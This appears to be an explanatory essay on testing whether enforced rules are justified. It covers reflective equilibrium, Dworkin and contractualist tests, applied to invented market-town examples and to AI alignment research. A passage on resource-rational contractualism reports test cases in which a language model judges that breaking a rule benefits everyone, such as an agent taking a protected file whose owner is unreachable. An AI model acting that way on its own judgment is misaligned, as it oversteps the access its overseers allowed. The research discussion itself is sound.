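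Rawls (1999) shortened the list in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. We can set aside judgments we make with hesitation, when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain. He also stopped relying on a large group of judges, and wrote that for the purposes of the book only the views of the author and the reader counted. This makes the method easier to use but removes a safeguard, because in 1951 Rawls had expected individual quirks to cancel out across many people's judgments.

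### Excluding a judgment or giving it less weight

Rawls's conditions exclude a tainted judgment completely, but some philosophers would admit more judgments. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports Joseph Raz's objection that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be rejected later, but is no reason to dismiss it at the start. Its example is a person with far-right commitments who also feels faintly and uncertainly drawn to equality. If she excludes every judgment she isn't confident about, she will discard the ones most likely to correct her views.

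This argument is stronger for hesitant judgments than for self-interested ones. A person may hesitate only because they have not thought about the question yet. But a shopkeeper who believes the town should ban street vendors probably believes it because vendors take his customers, which has no bearing on whether the ban is justified.

She could give such a belief a small weight instead of excluding it, but small weights add up, as discounted fines do. Suppose a council of shopkeepers passes five rules on licences, stall sizes, opening hours, deliveries and signs. A resident gives a weight of 0.3 to each rule and a weight of 1 to her conviction that officials should not rig trade in their own favour. The five rules all fit the principle that a town should protect its established shops, so together they outweigh her conviction by 1.5 to 1.

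Excluding all five would prevent this, but she might lose a sensible rule about stall sizes that keeps the fire exits clear. Discounting the five as a group is better, since one motive could explain them all, as with five fines from one hostile inspector. She can then restore the rule on stall sizes if she finds a separate reason for it.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls distinguished two versions of the method, now called *narrow* and *wide* reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person considers only principles that roughly match what she already thinks, and smooths out the irregularities. In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly come to accept, along with the philosophical arguments for each, and her views may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide version, although nobody can examine every possible principle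 and he compared only a few.

Even a narrow search can lead to unexpected conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry gives the example of people who think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. They may then notice that everybody ages but people do not change race. A rule that treats the old differently from the young need not leave one person worse off than another if it is applied over whole lifetimes. Some conclude that rationing by age might sometimes be acceptable.

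Norman Daniels developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium. Daniels (1996), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, reprints his 1979 argument that agreement between judgments and principles is not enough, because the judgments may reflect only class, culture, self-interest or historical accident. He added a third element, *background theories*, including theories of what a person is, how societies work and what morality is for. All three have to fit together, and a person can revise any of them.

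Background theories help only if they have some support of their own, a requirement known as the *independence constraint*. Suppose a resident defends the vendor ban by saying that street food is dangerous, but her only reason for believing this is that the town bans it. Her theory about food adds no support to her original judgment. Hospital records would add some, because doctors compile them independently of the by-laws.

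### Four rules and one principle

In an invented example, a resident applies the method, starting with four rules that her town enforces. She is only 60% confident that the vendor ban is justified, which is about what a few fines from an inspector with uncertain motives would warrant. Vendors in this town pay for a licence, but nobody inspects their kitchens before issuing one.

She looks for a principle behind the rules and proposes that a town should restrict trade when, and only when, this protects buyers from a serious risk they cannot see.

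| Enforced rule | Her confidence that it is justified | Does the principle support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not sell spoiled meat | 99% | Yes |
| Do not use false weights | 95% | Yes, because buyers cannot see that they are getting less than they paid for |
| Keep raw meat away from cooked food | 85% | Yes |
| Do not sell food without a licence | 60% | No, because a licence says nothing about the kitchen |

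She can give up her belief in the ban or change the principle. Her low confidence in the ban is a reason to give up the belief. She can also explain why she held it. The town's officials called the ban a hygiene rule, and both they and the licensed shops profit from it. Rawls observed that people are especially likely to revise a judgment when they find an explanation that undermines their confidence in it.

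But the misfit could also mean the principle is too narrow. Inspectors cannot check sellers they don't know about, so she might add that a town may also require whatever inspectors need to find risky sellers. This addition seems reasonable, and it applies beyond the case that prompted it, for example to a register of home bakers. It supports a free register of vendors but still not a costly licence that keeps good cooks out of the market, so she ends up with a rule that the town does not enforce.

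She could fully justify the ban by adding the principle that a town may protect the income of its established shops. Under that principle, the town could also stop a new bakery from opening next to an old one, which she is sure would be wrong. To keep a judgment she holds with 60% confidence, she would have to give up one she holds much more firmly.

The result depends on the facts. If the town inspected every kitchen before issuing a licence, the ban might have fitted her original principle. If unlicensed stalls had caused an outbreak of food poisoning that nobody could trace, she would have a much stronger reason to accept at least a register.

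### A formal model

Critics have long complained that "fit" is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a model that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed set of sentences, together with the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model rates each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

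- *Account* is how well the theory matches the commitments.
- *Systematicity* is how much follows from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how many of the initial commitments survive.

With *N* as the number of sentences in the topic, counting a sentence and its negation once, the formulas are:

account = 1 − (penalties / *N*)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the theory's content)²

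faithfulness = 1 − (initial commitments given up / *N*)²

The penalty in the first formula is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view. A theory's content includes its principles and everything that follows from them. A weighted sum gives the overall score, and in their main examples Beisbart and colleagues used these weights:

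Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness

The computer first finds the theory with the highest score for the current commitments. It then holds that theory fixed, finds the commitments that score highest with it, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The process always stops because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

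The resident's case has five sentences: her original principle and, for each of the four rules, the claim that it is justified. The principle implies that the first three rules are justified and the vendor ban is not. She starts committed to all four rules.

| Where she might end up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the principle and treat each rule as a principle of its own | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.802 |
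| Accept the principle but keep the ban | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Accept the principle and reject the ban | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

The model adopts the principle in its first step and rejects the ban in its second. If the weights of account and faithfulness are swapped, the bottom two scores swap too, and she keeps both the principle and the ban it condemns. Beisbart and colleagues would not call that an equilibrium, because the principle and the ban contradict each other. Critics often object that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets.

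The example also shows that the model ignores how confident she is in each commitment, so it would have rejected the ban just as readily if that had been the rule she was surest of. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

The model also counts principles without accounting for how complicated each one is. If the topic included the sentence "restrict trade to protect buyers from hidden risks or to raise money for the inspector's office", and that sentence implied that all four rules were justified, it would score a perfect 1. The paper suggests leaving convoluted principles out of the topic. Whoever chooses the sentences then has to make an important part of the judgment before the computer starts.

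Their simulations used a topic of seven sentences with two rival principles. In one run, the initial commitments contradicted each other, and the process dropped the one that was hardest to combine with the rest. They then ran the process on 500 random sets of initial commitments, and 95% of the runs ended at the highest score possible from their starting point. Of those, 75% reached full equilibrium, in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. Some runs miss the best score because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and reaching that score sometimes requires changing both at once.

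These results show that the method can be stated consistently and usually does well by its own measures, but not that people who use it will agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual reaches an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

### Dworkin on precedents and mistakes

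Judges face a similar problem when they decide a new case in light of old ones. In *Natural Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) argues that they should look for the principles that best justify the legal record as a whole. He compares judges to novelists who write a book together, one chapter each. A novelist who receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* has to decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or whether a greedy society has corrupted him. If the text rules out one reading, she must use the other, but if both fit, she chooses the one that makes the better novel.

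An interpretation of the law likewise has to *fit* past decisions and show them in a good moral light. The fit need not be perfect. A judge may set some decisions aside as mistakes, though Dworkin doesn't say how many. He suggests that a judge might set a rough threshold of fit and then choose the morally best interpretation that meets it. He warns against treating the threshold as exact, because an interpretation that is far better morally may deserve a more lenient test.

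Suppose the town's magistrates have decided 20 cases about market rules. In 17 they protected buyers from hidden risks, and in three they upheld fines on clean stalls that had no licence. A magistrate could accept the hidden-risk principle and treat those three decisions as mistakes. If vendors with clean, unlicensed stalls had lost all 20 cases, she could not honestly say that the law protected them. Dworkin's example is a long, unbroken series of decisions in favour of companies that made defective products. A judge who believes in consumers' rights cannot interpret that record as recognising them, because it would then look cynical or incoherent.

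A learner who wants to know which norms are justified has more freedom than the magistrate. The magistrate has to fit past decisions because she is deciding what the law is, and Dworkin thinks courts have a moral duty to treat people according to consistent principles. The learner needs to fit those decisions only as far as they are good evidence. If all 20 earlier magistrates owned shops, the learner could disregard all their decisions, although the magistrate might still have to follow them.

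### Constitutions for language models

Brophy's *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the method to training language models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI technique, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy thinks this resembles reflective equilibrium, except that conflicts with firm judgments about particular cases do not change the principles. At most, the model can interpret a principle flexibly, much as the US Supreme Court can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it.

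Brophy proposes making the principles revisable too, and filtering out unreliable judgments before they enter the process. The filter would matter for systems that learn from human ratings, because people who rate answers in a hurry, or who lose pay if they disagree with their colleagues, would fail Rawls's tests in much the same way as the inspector. Brophy's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much a trained system would improve. Revisable principles also carry a risk if the judgments that revise them come from biased raters, because two-way adjustment will then spread the bias from particular answers to the principles.

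### Coherent and unjust

A second invented town enforces three rules. It fines street vendors, forbids home deliveries and exempts licensed shops from inspection. All three follow from the principle that trade belongs to the established shops. Residents who accept this principle score 1 on every measure in Beisbart and colleagues' model, so their total is 1, the highest possible. The resident who gave up a rule because it protected nobody scored 0.996.

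Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* sets out this kind of objection as Richard Brandt and Peter Singer raised it in the 1970s. Brandt wrote that the search for coherence may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". He thought that a firm conviction is by itself no better than a fiction, and that one coherent set of fictions is no better than another. Singer suggested that many of our moral judgments come from discarded religions, or from customs that helped a group survive in conditions that no longer exist. He added that two societies with different initial judgments might each find a different theory "valid", and then neither could be wrong.

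Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium can include these criticisms, because a person must also consider where her judgments came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry describes two ways to do this, both from Folke Tersman. A person can exclude judgments with a distorting origin, or she can admit them and revise them once she learns how they arose.

A resident of the second town might discover that shopkeepers wrote all three rules, and that the shops they exempted make as many people ill as the stalls do. Learning who wrote the rules undercuts her trust in them, but she needs other moral judgments to conclude that the rules are unjust, such as that vendors' interests matter as much as shopkeepers'.

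The reply therefore works only for people who already hold judgments that conflict with the shopkeepers' rules. Someone whom the town's schools have taught that vendors' interests don't count may learn who wrote the rules and see nothing wrong with it. The encyclopedia's current entry concedes that a person with an unshakeable commitment to random killing might still hold it in reflective equilibrium. It compares this person to a scientist who follows every laboratory procedure but will not give up creationism.

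T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, does not think everything in a carefully reached equilibrium is justified. When two people disagree, he asks where their reasoning diverged and whether either now has reason to revise a step. This answers Singer's worry that neither society could be wrong, since one may have made a worse decision along the way, though the people who made it may never notice.

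Brandt wanted to avoid moral intuitions and build ethics on desires that survive criticism by facts and logic. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry points out that institutions shape people's desires as well as their judgments. So a shopkeeper who knows all the facts may still want the vendors gone.

Singer later complained that a method which can accommodate every criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon agrees that it accommodates a great deal, but argues that it still rules out treating any class of judgments as justified in advance or excluding any class of considered judgments altogether. Someone who learns from sanctions therefore cannot treat enforced rules as ground truth, or dismiss a considered judgment merely because it agrees with an enforced rule.

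The best protection against a coherent set of prejudices is probably to consider judgments that the same enforcers did not shape. Wolff and de Shalit did something like this in a 2007 study of social disadvantage, which the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes. They interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. A resident of the second town could talk to the vendors in the same way, but the basic method doesn't require this, and if she never does, she may remain content with the rules.

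## Contractualist and public-justification tests

Under a contractualist test, a resident must weigh the objections of everyone a rule affects before calling it justified. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives Scanlon's formula: an act is wrong if, in the circumstances, it violates any set of principles for regulating behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The agreement is hypothetical, so whether a vendor or shopkeeper actually complains about a rule does not settle whether they have good grounds to reject it.

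A learner can apply the formula to a rule in four steps:

1. List the standpoints that the rule affects.
2. State the strongest objection that a person in each standpoint has to living under the rule.
3. Do the same for every serious alternative, including having no rule.
4. Compare the objections one at a time. A person can reasonably reject the rule if, under some alternative, nobody would have an objection as strong as theirs.

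### A licence rule and a hygiene standard

An imaginary town charges £2,000 a year for a licence to sell food and issues it without inspecting the seller's kitchen. The council could instead adopt a hygiene standard that requires every shop and stall to keep food cold and let an inspector check.

| Standpoint | Strongest objection to the licence rule | Strongest objection to the common standard | Strongest objection to no rule |
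|---|---|---|---|
| Cook who can't afford a licence | She loses her living, although her food is safe | A cool box costs £150 | Careless sellers give stalls a bad name |
| Customer | Licensed kitchens may still be dirty | Lunch costs slightly more | She may fall seriously ill from a risk she can't see |
| Licensed shopkeeper | He has to pay for a licence | He loses some trade to the stalls | He loses some trade to the stalls |

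The cook can reasonably reject the licence rule, because nobody would lose nearly as much under the common standard. The customer can reasonably reject having no rule. The shopkeeper can object to the common standard, but he would keep his shop, so his objection is weaker than the cook's to the licence rule. The standard therefore passes, at least until someone thinks of a better rule, such as the same standard with cool boxes on loan.

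This result depends on the facts. If the standard required a £20,000 steel kitchen, the cook could reject it too. If competition from the stalls would ruin the shopkeeper, his objection might be as strong as hers, and the council would need to look for a third rule.

Only individual people can object, and only on their own behalf, so the table has no row for the inspector's office, even though it would lose its licence fees. A person's objection doesn't have to be about money or health. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a lawn that will survive if 90% of people keep off it. People could reject as disrespectful a principle that let only a privileged racial minority walk there, even if they would prefer that nobody walked on it.

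### Living under a rule

The test applies to principles because a rule can burden people in ways that no single application of it does. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives two reasons. Small burdens on the same person add up. A licence fee of £5.50 a day, for example, comes to about £2,000 a year. People also want security. If inspectors could enter home kitchens at any hour, a home baker could never count on being left alone, even if each visit took only ten minutes.

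Scanlon uses the same point against an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If only those years counted, White could reject any principle that let Grey keep the organ. But under a principle that required such gifts, White could lose the organ as soon as somebody else needed it more. Scanlon thinks this leaves White without sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets Grey keep it, though he allows that others may disagree.

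### Where enforcement comes in

The four steps don't mention fines. The inspector's motives don't matter either, because Scanlon holds that a person's intention doesn't directly determine whether an act is permissible. In one of his examples, a dying patient wants a drug that will relieve great pain but also cause death. If a doctor may give the drug out of mercy, a doctor hoping for an inheritance may give it too, although we would think much less of the second doctor. Similarly, fining a filthy kitchen under a justified rule may be permissible even if the inspector is greedy.

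Enforcement can still help a learner fill in the table. For example, a conscientious inspector's fines are evidence of how dangerous unlicensed food is, and the customer's objection depends on that danger.

Sanctions can also show that a practice exists, which sometimes matters in its own right. Scanlon defends a Principle of Established Practices for cases where people need a shared practice to avoid a result that each has strong reason not to want. On this principle, if they widely accept a practice that is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome, it is wrong to violate it, even if another practice would have worked as well. His example is privacy. People need conventions about which messages and rooms are off limits, and these conventions differ between societies.

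Regular sanctions are good evidence that a practice is in force. But people sometimes enforce practices they privately reject, so the learner has to check separately whether people accept the practice and whether it is fair.

### Public justification in Rawls, Gaus and Forst

Scanlon's theory is about right and wrong in general, while theories of public justification usually address only when some people may use political power over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces the idea to a view of people as free and equal, in which nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority.

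The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the general principle that a coercive law is justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. *Consensus* views require that members be able to share these reasons, or at least the standards for judging them, while *convergence* views allow the reasons to differ. For example, one resident might support the hygiene standard to prevent illness and another because her religion requires clean food. A convergence theorist would count both reasons, but most consensus theorists would not count the religious one.

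These theories also differ in how far they idealize people. Someone may oppose a law out of confusion, laziness or spite, so nearly all theorists ask what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned better. Idealizing people can also exclude the kind of acceptance that Williams distrusted, which comes only from the power it is supposed to justify. But if theorists idealize too much, a real resident may not see why she should care what her idealized counterpart would accept.

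In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls heavily idealizes the parties who choose principles. They are fully rational and choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Since each could turn out to be anyone, each has a self-interested reason to look after everyone. Rawls applied his later account of public justification to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so it would rarely cover a minor by-law.

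Gerald Gaus idealized people less and tested individual rules. In his theory, people have adequate information and reasoning but keep their own values, including moral and religious ones. Each person compares a rule with having no rule on the matter. The rule fails if even one person has sufficient reason to prefer no rule, provided that others can understand how that reason follows from the person's own standards.

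In *The Right to Justification*, Rainer Forst starts from the claim that everyone is owed a justification for the norms that bind them. He requires the reasons to be reciprocal and general, a requirement to which Scanlon compares his own view. Reciprocity means people can't claim for themselves what they refuse to others, or assume that others share their values. Generality means they can't leave out anyone affected. A shopkeeper who wants freedom to trade for himself but not for the stallholders fails reciprocity, and a council that never considers visiting vendors fails generality. Forst also wants the people under a rule to be able to demand and contest its justification in practice.

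| | What he tests | Who must have reason to accept it | How he idealizes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon | Principles of conduct | Anyone affected, taking others' reasons as seriously as their own | They know their circumstances and want to justify themselves to others |
| Rawls | The basic structure of a society | Its citizens, as free and equal | They are fully rational and don't know who they are |
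| Gaus | Single rules and laws | Every member of the public, by their own values | They have adequate information and reasoning |
| Forst | Norms that claim to bind everyone | Everyone the norm binds | Only their reciprocal and general reasons count |

### One rule, two verdicts

In a neighbouring town, food poisoning has emptied the market. The council there would inspect every kitchen before selling a licence. A cook who couldn't afford a licence would still gain a little from the rule, because the shops would recover and she could work in one. The invented figures below show how much better off each person would be than with no rule.

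| | Cook | Shopkeeper | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence rule | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Common standard | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Both rules meet Gaus's condition, since everyone prefers either one to having no rule. Neither is better for everybody, and Gaus leaves the choice between such rules to social evolution. If the town has settled on the licence rule, that rule is publicly justified. But the cook can reject it under Scanlon's test, because she would gain three units by moving to the common standard while the shopkeeper would lose only two. The cook also has the least of anyone.

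Other rules pass Scanlon's test and fail Gaus's. A levy of £1 a year might buy cool boxes for the poorest vendors. The burden is trivial compared with the loss of a living, so on Scanlon's view nobody can reasonably reject the levy. But if one resident sincerely believes that poor people don't deserve help, his values give him no reason to prefer the levy to having no levy, and on Gaus's view he can block it.

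Gaus would say that making this man pay fails to respect him. Scanlon responds by asking about respect for the people whose need the man dismisses. Scanlon admits that his disagreement with Gaus is itself moral, in a broad sense, because it concerns how people should take one another's reasons into account. A learner therefore needs a moral view of her own to choose between the tests.

A learner starts by asking whether a rule is justified, but Gaus's test is for the slightly different question of whether coercion is justified. People have good reason to follow many rules that nobody should back with force, such as thanking the cook. If a rule fails the test, that is therefore clearer evidence against fining people who break it than against the rule itself.

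### Is "reasonable" already a moral word?

Critics have long suspected Scanlon's test of being circular. If the cook may reject the licence rule because it is wrong, the learner has to know whether the rule is wrong before she can apply the test, and by then she no longer needs it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism says that "it is wrong" isn't an admissible objection to a rule. Wrongness doesn't happen to anyone in particular, and we find out whether a rule is wrong by comparing what it does to different people. A cook, for example, would have to object that she would lose her living. Scanlon adds that "reasonable" often has no moral meaning. Someone who refuses to believe what the evidence clearly supports is unreasonable without being wicked. A person can reasonably reject a principle if she has sufficient reason to reject it after taking other people's reasons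 into account.

He accepts that the test has some morality built in, since it counts everybody's reasons and gives similar reasons equal weight. He also acknowledges a difficulty that these replies don't remove. Comparing the security of keeping one's organs with the chance to demand someone else's is supposed to explain why Grey may keep his organ. Yet nearly everyone is sure that he may, while far fewer could say how the two compare.

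Two careful learners could thus agree on every entry in the vendor table and still disagree at the fourth step. But they would at least know that they disagreed about how losing a living compares with losing some trade, which is an easier question to argue about than whether the rule is fair.

### Many small burdens against one large one

In Scanlon's 1998 version, we compare each objection only with the strongest single objection on the other side. In one of his examples, a technician at a television station is in great pain, and the station can help him only by interrupting a match that a huge audience is watching. No viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as the technician's pain, so the station has to help, however many viewers there are.

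The same reasoning favours the cook. If abolishing the licence rule added a penny a day to the price of lunch for 10,000 customers, they would lose £36,500 a year in total, which might be more than the cook earns. But each customer would lose only £3.65 a year, and none of them could claim that this outweighs her livelihood.

Comparing single objections works badly when the burdens are equal. If a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or two strangers on another, the comparison produces a tie, yet it seems wrong to save the one instead of the two. Scanlon used to say that the second stranger in the pair breaks the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that neither of the two has a stronger complaint of their own than the person on the other rock.

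Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to consider only the strongest opposing reason, because a principle has to take everyone's reasons into account. In his revised view, equal reasons on opposite sides counterbalance each other. Suppose four people are on one rock and three are on another, and one of the four objects to a principle that would let the rescuer save the three instead. Her three companions' reasons don't strengthen hers, but they counterbalance those of the three people on the other rock. This leaves her own reason unopposed, so she can reject the principle.

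Even with this revision, Scanlon holds that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The television company may owe its viewers an uninterrupted match, but that obligation lapses when someone is in agony, which leaves no relevant reasons to add up on the viewers' side. He has no general account of relevance, which he considers a partly moral question, or of how many smaller burdens outweigh a larger one. The customers' pennies are probably still irrelevant to whether a cook may work, but the revised test gives a learner no clear answer if 200 shop assistants would each lose a month's wages.

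### Rules that somebody always rejects

A test that gives everyone a veto may reject almost every rule. If each of 1,000 residents independently had a 1% chance of having sufficient reason to reject a rule, the rule would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. Even if each resident's chance were 0.1%, almost two rules in three would fail.

In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham raises a version of this objection against Gaus and his followers. People disagree about public justification itself as well as about particular laws. Billingham argues that if convergence theorists respond to this disagreement in a way that fits their aim of avoiding moral authoritarianism, few if any laws will be justified.

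Defenders can point out that Gaus compares each rule with no rule at all. Even a resident who hates the details of the theft law probably prefers it to having none. Better-informed people would also withdraw some objections, and the remaining objections wouldn't be independent, so the arithmetic above is too pessimistic. But this defence works best for rules that everyone badly needs. It is much weaker for a licence fee, which many people could live without, and it fails for the levy that one resident rejects on principle.

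Scanlon avoids most of the problem because his test weighs each person's objection against other people's. But a resident may then live under a rule that her own values give her no reason to accept. For a learner who wants to know whether a rule is justified, Scanlon's test is usually more informative, because a rule that offends one person would fail Gaus's test just as a rule that ruins a hundred would.

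### RAWL·E: agents that look after the worst-off

Researchers have tried to turn ideas like these into programs. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) start from a complaint close to Hume's, that agents can pick up bad norms by learning from how others behave.

RAWL·E agents use *maximin*, the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. After each action, an agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It then gives itself a "self-directed sanction", which it adds to the ordinary reward it learns from by trial and error. In the experiments, the sanction was +0.4 if the minimum rose, −0.4 if the agent had passed up a chance to raise it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers liken the positive sanction to happiness at helping and the negative one to guilt. Each agent thus enforces on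 itself a moral principle that the designers chose.

Four agents gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. In one scenario, short agents could reach only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the other scenario, each agent could harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grew more than others. The researchers compared RAWL·E agents with ordinary learning agents over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. Both kinds earned a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, so the ordinary agents weren't purely selfish. The RAWL·E agents earned less for finding and eating berries, to offset their extra rewards.

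| Allotment scenario, averages | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Well-being of the whole group | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate fewest | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of a run, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Well-being is roughly how long an agent could live on its health and stored berries. The improvements in the top three rows were statistically significant and medium to large. The difference in berries eaten was not significant, and the difference in survival was negligible in size. The other scenario showed the same pattern, but less strongly. RAWL·E agents also developed more cooperative norms, which the researchers counted as established once 90% of the agents shared them. Under one such norm, an agent throws a berry if it is healthy,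 has some berries and sees a neighbour doing badly.

Maximin is only a proxy for agreement, because the agents never consider whether anyone could object. In a hypothetical case, three agents have 5, 6 and 20 days to live. One action moves 5 days from the agent with the most to the agent with the fewest. Another takes 0.8 days from the middle agent and gives 0.1 to the agent with the fewest. Both raise the minimum, so both earn +0.4, although the middle agent has a good objection to the second. An agent that counts only health and berries also can't recognize a complaint about disrespect, like the one about the lawn.

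Rawls used the veil of ignorance to argue for principles governing a whole society's institutions, and did not propose maximin as a guide to each small act. The agents could also observe everyone's well-being directly, which residents cannot do. Woodgate and colleagues suggest using several moral principles in future and studying what happens when they conflict. A proposal published the following summer replaced the fixed principle with an attempt to estimate what people would agree to.

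### Resource-rational contractualism

Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate it, but this is rarely possible. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreement these people would reach, using as much effort as the case deserves. A system could consult real people, simulate a negotiation between them, imagine what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or follow an existing rule. The paper treats rules as stored results of earlier bargains, which take little effort to use and are usually good enough. The idea comes from psychology, where *Resource rational contractualism* presents human moral thinking as a search for mutually beneficial agreements under limited resources.

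One way to measure an agreement's quality is the *Nash product*, in which each person's gain over not cooperating is multiplied together. The system then chooses the method *m* with the highest expected value of:

(gain₁ × gain₂ × … × gainₙ) − cost of using *m*

In the town with the empty market, the licence rule has a product of 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 and the common standard has a product of 4 × 2 × 4 = 32. Suppose that following the licence rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a negotiation to find the better rule takes 10. Subtracting the effort leaves net values of 11 and 22, so the system should simulate. If the simulation took 25 units, the common standard's net value would be 7, and the system should stick to the licence rule. An enforced rule can therefore survive because re-examining it takes too much effort, even though the cook could reasonably reject it.

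If everyone's gains were measured in units half the size, the formula's products would be eight times as large, and simulating would win again unless someone rescaled the costs. The formula also makes sense only for arrangements that leave everyone better off, since two people's losses would multiply to a positive number.

Levine and colleagues tested the general idea on language models with 240 short cases. In half of them, following the usual rule was also the best bargain. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone, as when an agent needs a protected file and can't reach the colleague who owns it. Models told to follow rules used little text but did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods did well on accuracy and used an intermediate amount of text. The benefit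 was clearest for the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and, in the hard cases, took the best bargain as correct. The experiment therefore shows that models can carry out the method when told to, but not that the method's verdicts are right.

The link between a rule and the agreement behind it is the most useful idea here for someone learning from sanctions. In one example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour of a New Year's Eve party is attending or has agreed to it. A police officer who didn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. A learner who knew could accept that the ban is a good rule and still give the penalty no weight as evidence that this party was wrong.

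### Bargaining power and fairness

Mutual benefit is a different standard from Scanlon's. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that the psychological theory conflates two traditions: contractarianism, in which self-interested people strike a bargain, and contractualism, in which they want to justify themselves to one another. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead aim for rules nobody can reasonably reject, and think much of their framework would still hold. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, two of them, Gabriel and Franklin, have since proposed a version centred on impartial deliberation.

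The difference matters when enforcement is already biased. Suppose shops and stalls are dividing £10,000 of trade, and each would get nothing without a deal. The Nash product is largest when they take £5,000 each. Now suppose an inspector who favours the shops would use fines to secure them £6,000 even if talks failed. The Nash product is then largest when the shops take £8,000 and the stalls £2,000. The fines are no evidence that the shops deserve more, but they give the shops more bargaining power, and under the formula the result still counts as mutual benefit.

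Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, so they could reply that the threat of unfair fines shouldn't count. But then someone has to decide which fines are unfair before the bargaining starts. In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman (2026) argue more generally that a complete theory must also address whether existing distributions and power hierarchies are just. They add that people are poor at simulating the other side of a negotiation, because they overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with it. A shopkeeper who imagines what the vendors would accept may well imagine terms that favor the shopkeeper.

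### Delegating decisions to a legitimate authority

People can also save effort by letting someone else decide. Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, suggest adding this to the theory's list of shortcuts. Their proposal gives a contractualist a reason to heed some sanctions, although Radkani and Saxe don't put it that way.

Residents have good reason to let one trained inspector decide whether a kitchen is clean enough. If a resident judges kitchens correctly 60% of the time and the inspector 90%, deferring to him cuts her error rate from 40% to 10%. Much of that benefit would disappear if vendors could ignore him whenever they disagreed, so residents could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. A vendor may therefore have reason to comply with an order she believes is mistaken, even if she knows her kitchen better than the inspector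 does and his order is poor evidence about it.

The reason to accept an inspector's judgment extends only to matters that people have reason to delegate. A cook might accept his judgment about how cold her food should be but not about who may trade. The reason also weakens if the inspector's office keeps the fines, because anyone he might fine could then reject the arrangement and ask for an inspector with nothing to gain.

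In *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply*, Radkani, Qian and Saxe (2025) presented online participants with 50 realistic rules, ranging from very good to very bad. Participants were more likely to endorse a rule, and to say they would follow it, if it came from a legitimate authority, meaning one that was impartial, competent and benevolent. This effect didn't depend on how good other people had previously judged the rule to be. A well-regarded inspector may therefore win support for a bad rule as well as a good one, so the cook would still need to compare objections to find out whether the rule was good.

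## Hard cases where the methods disagree

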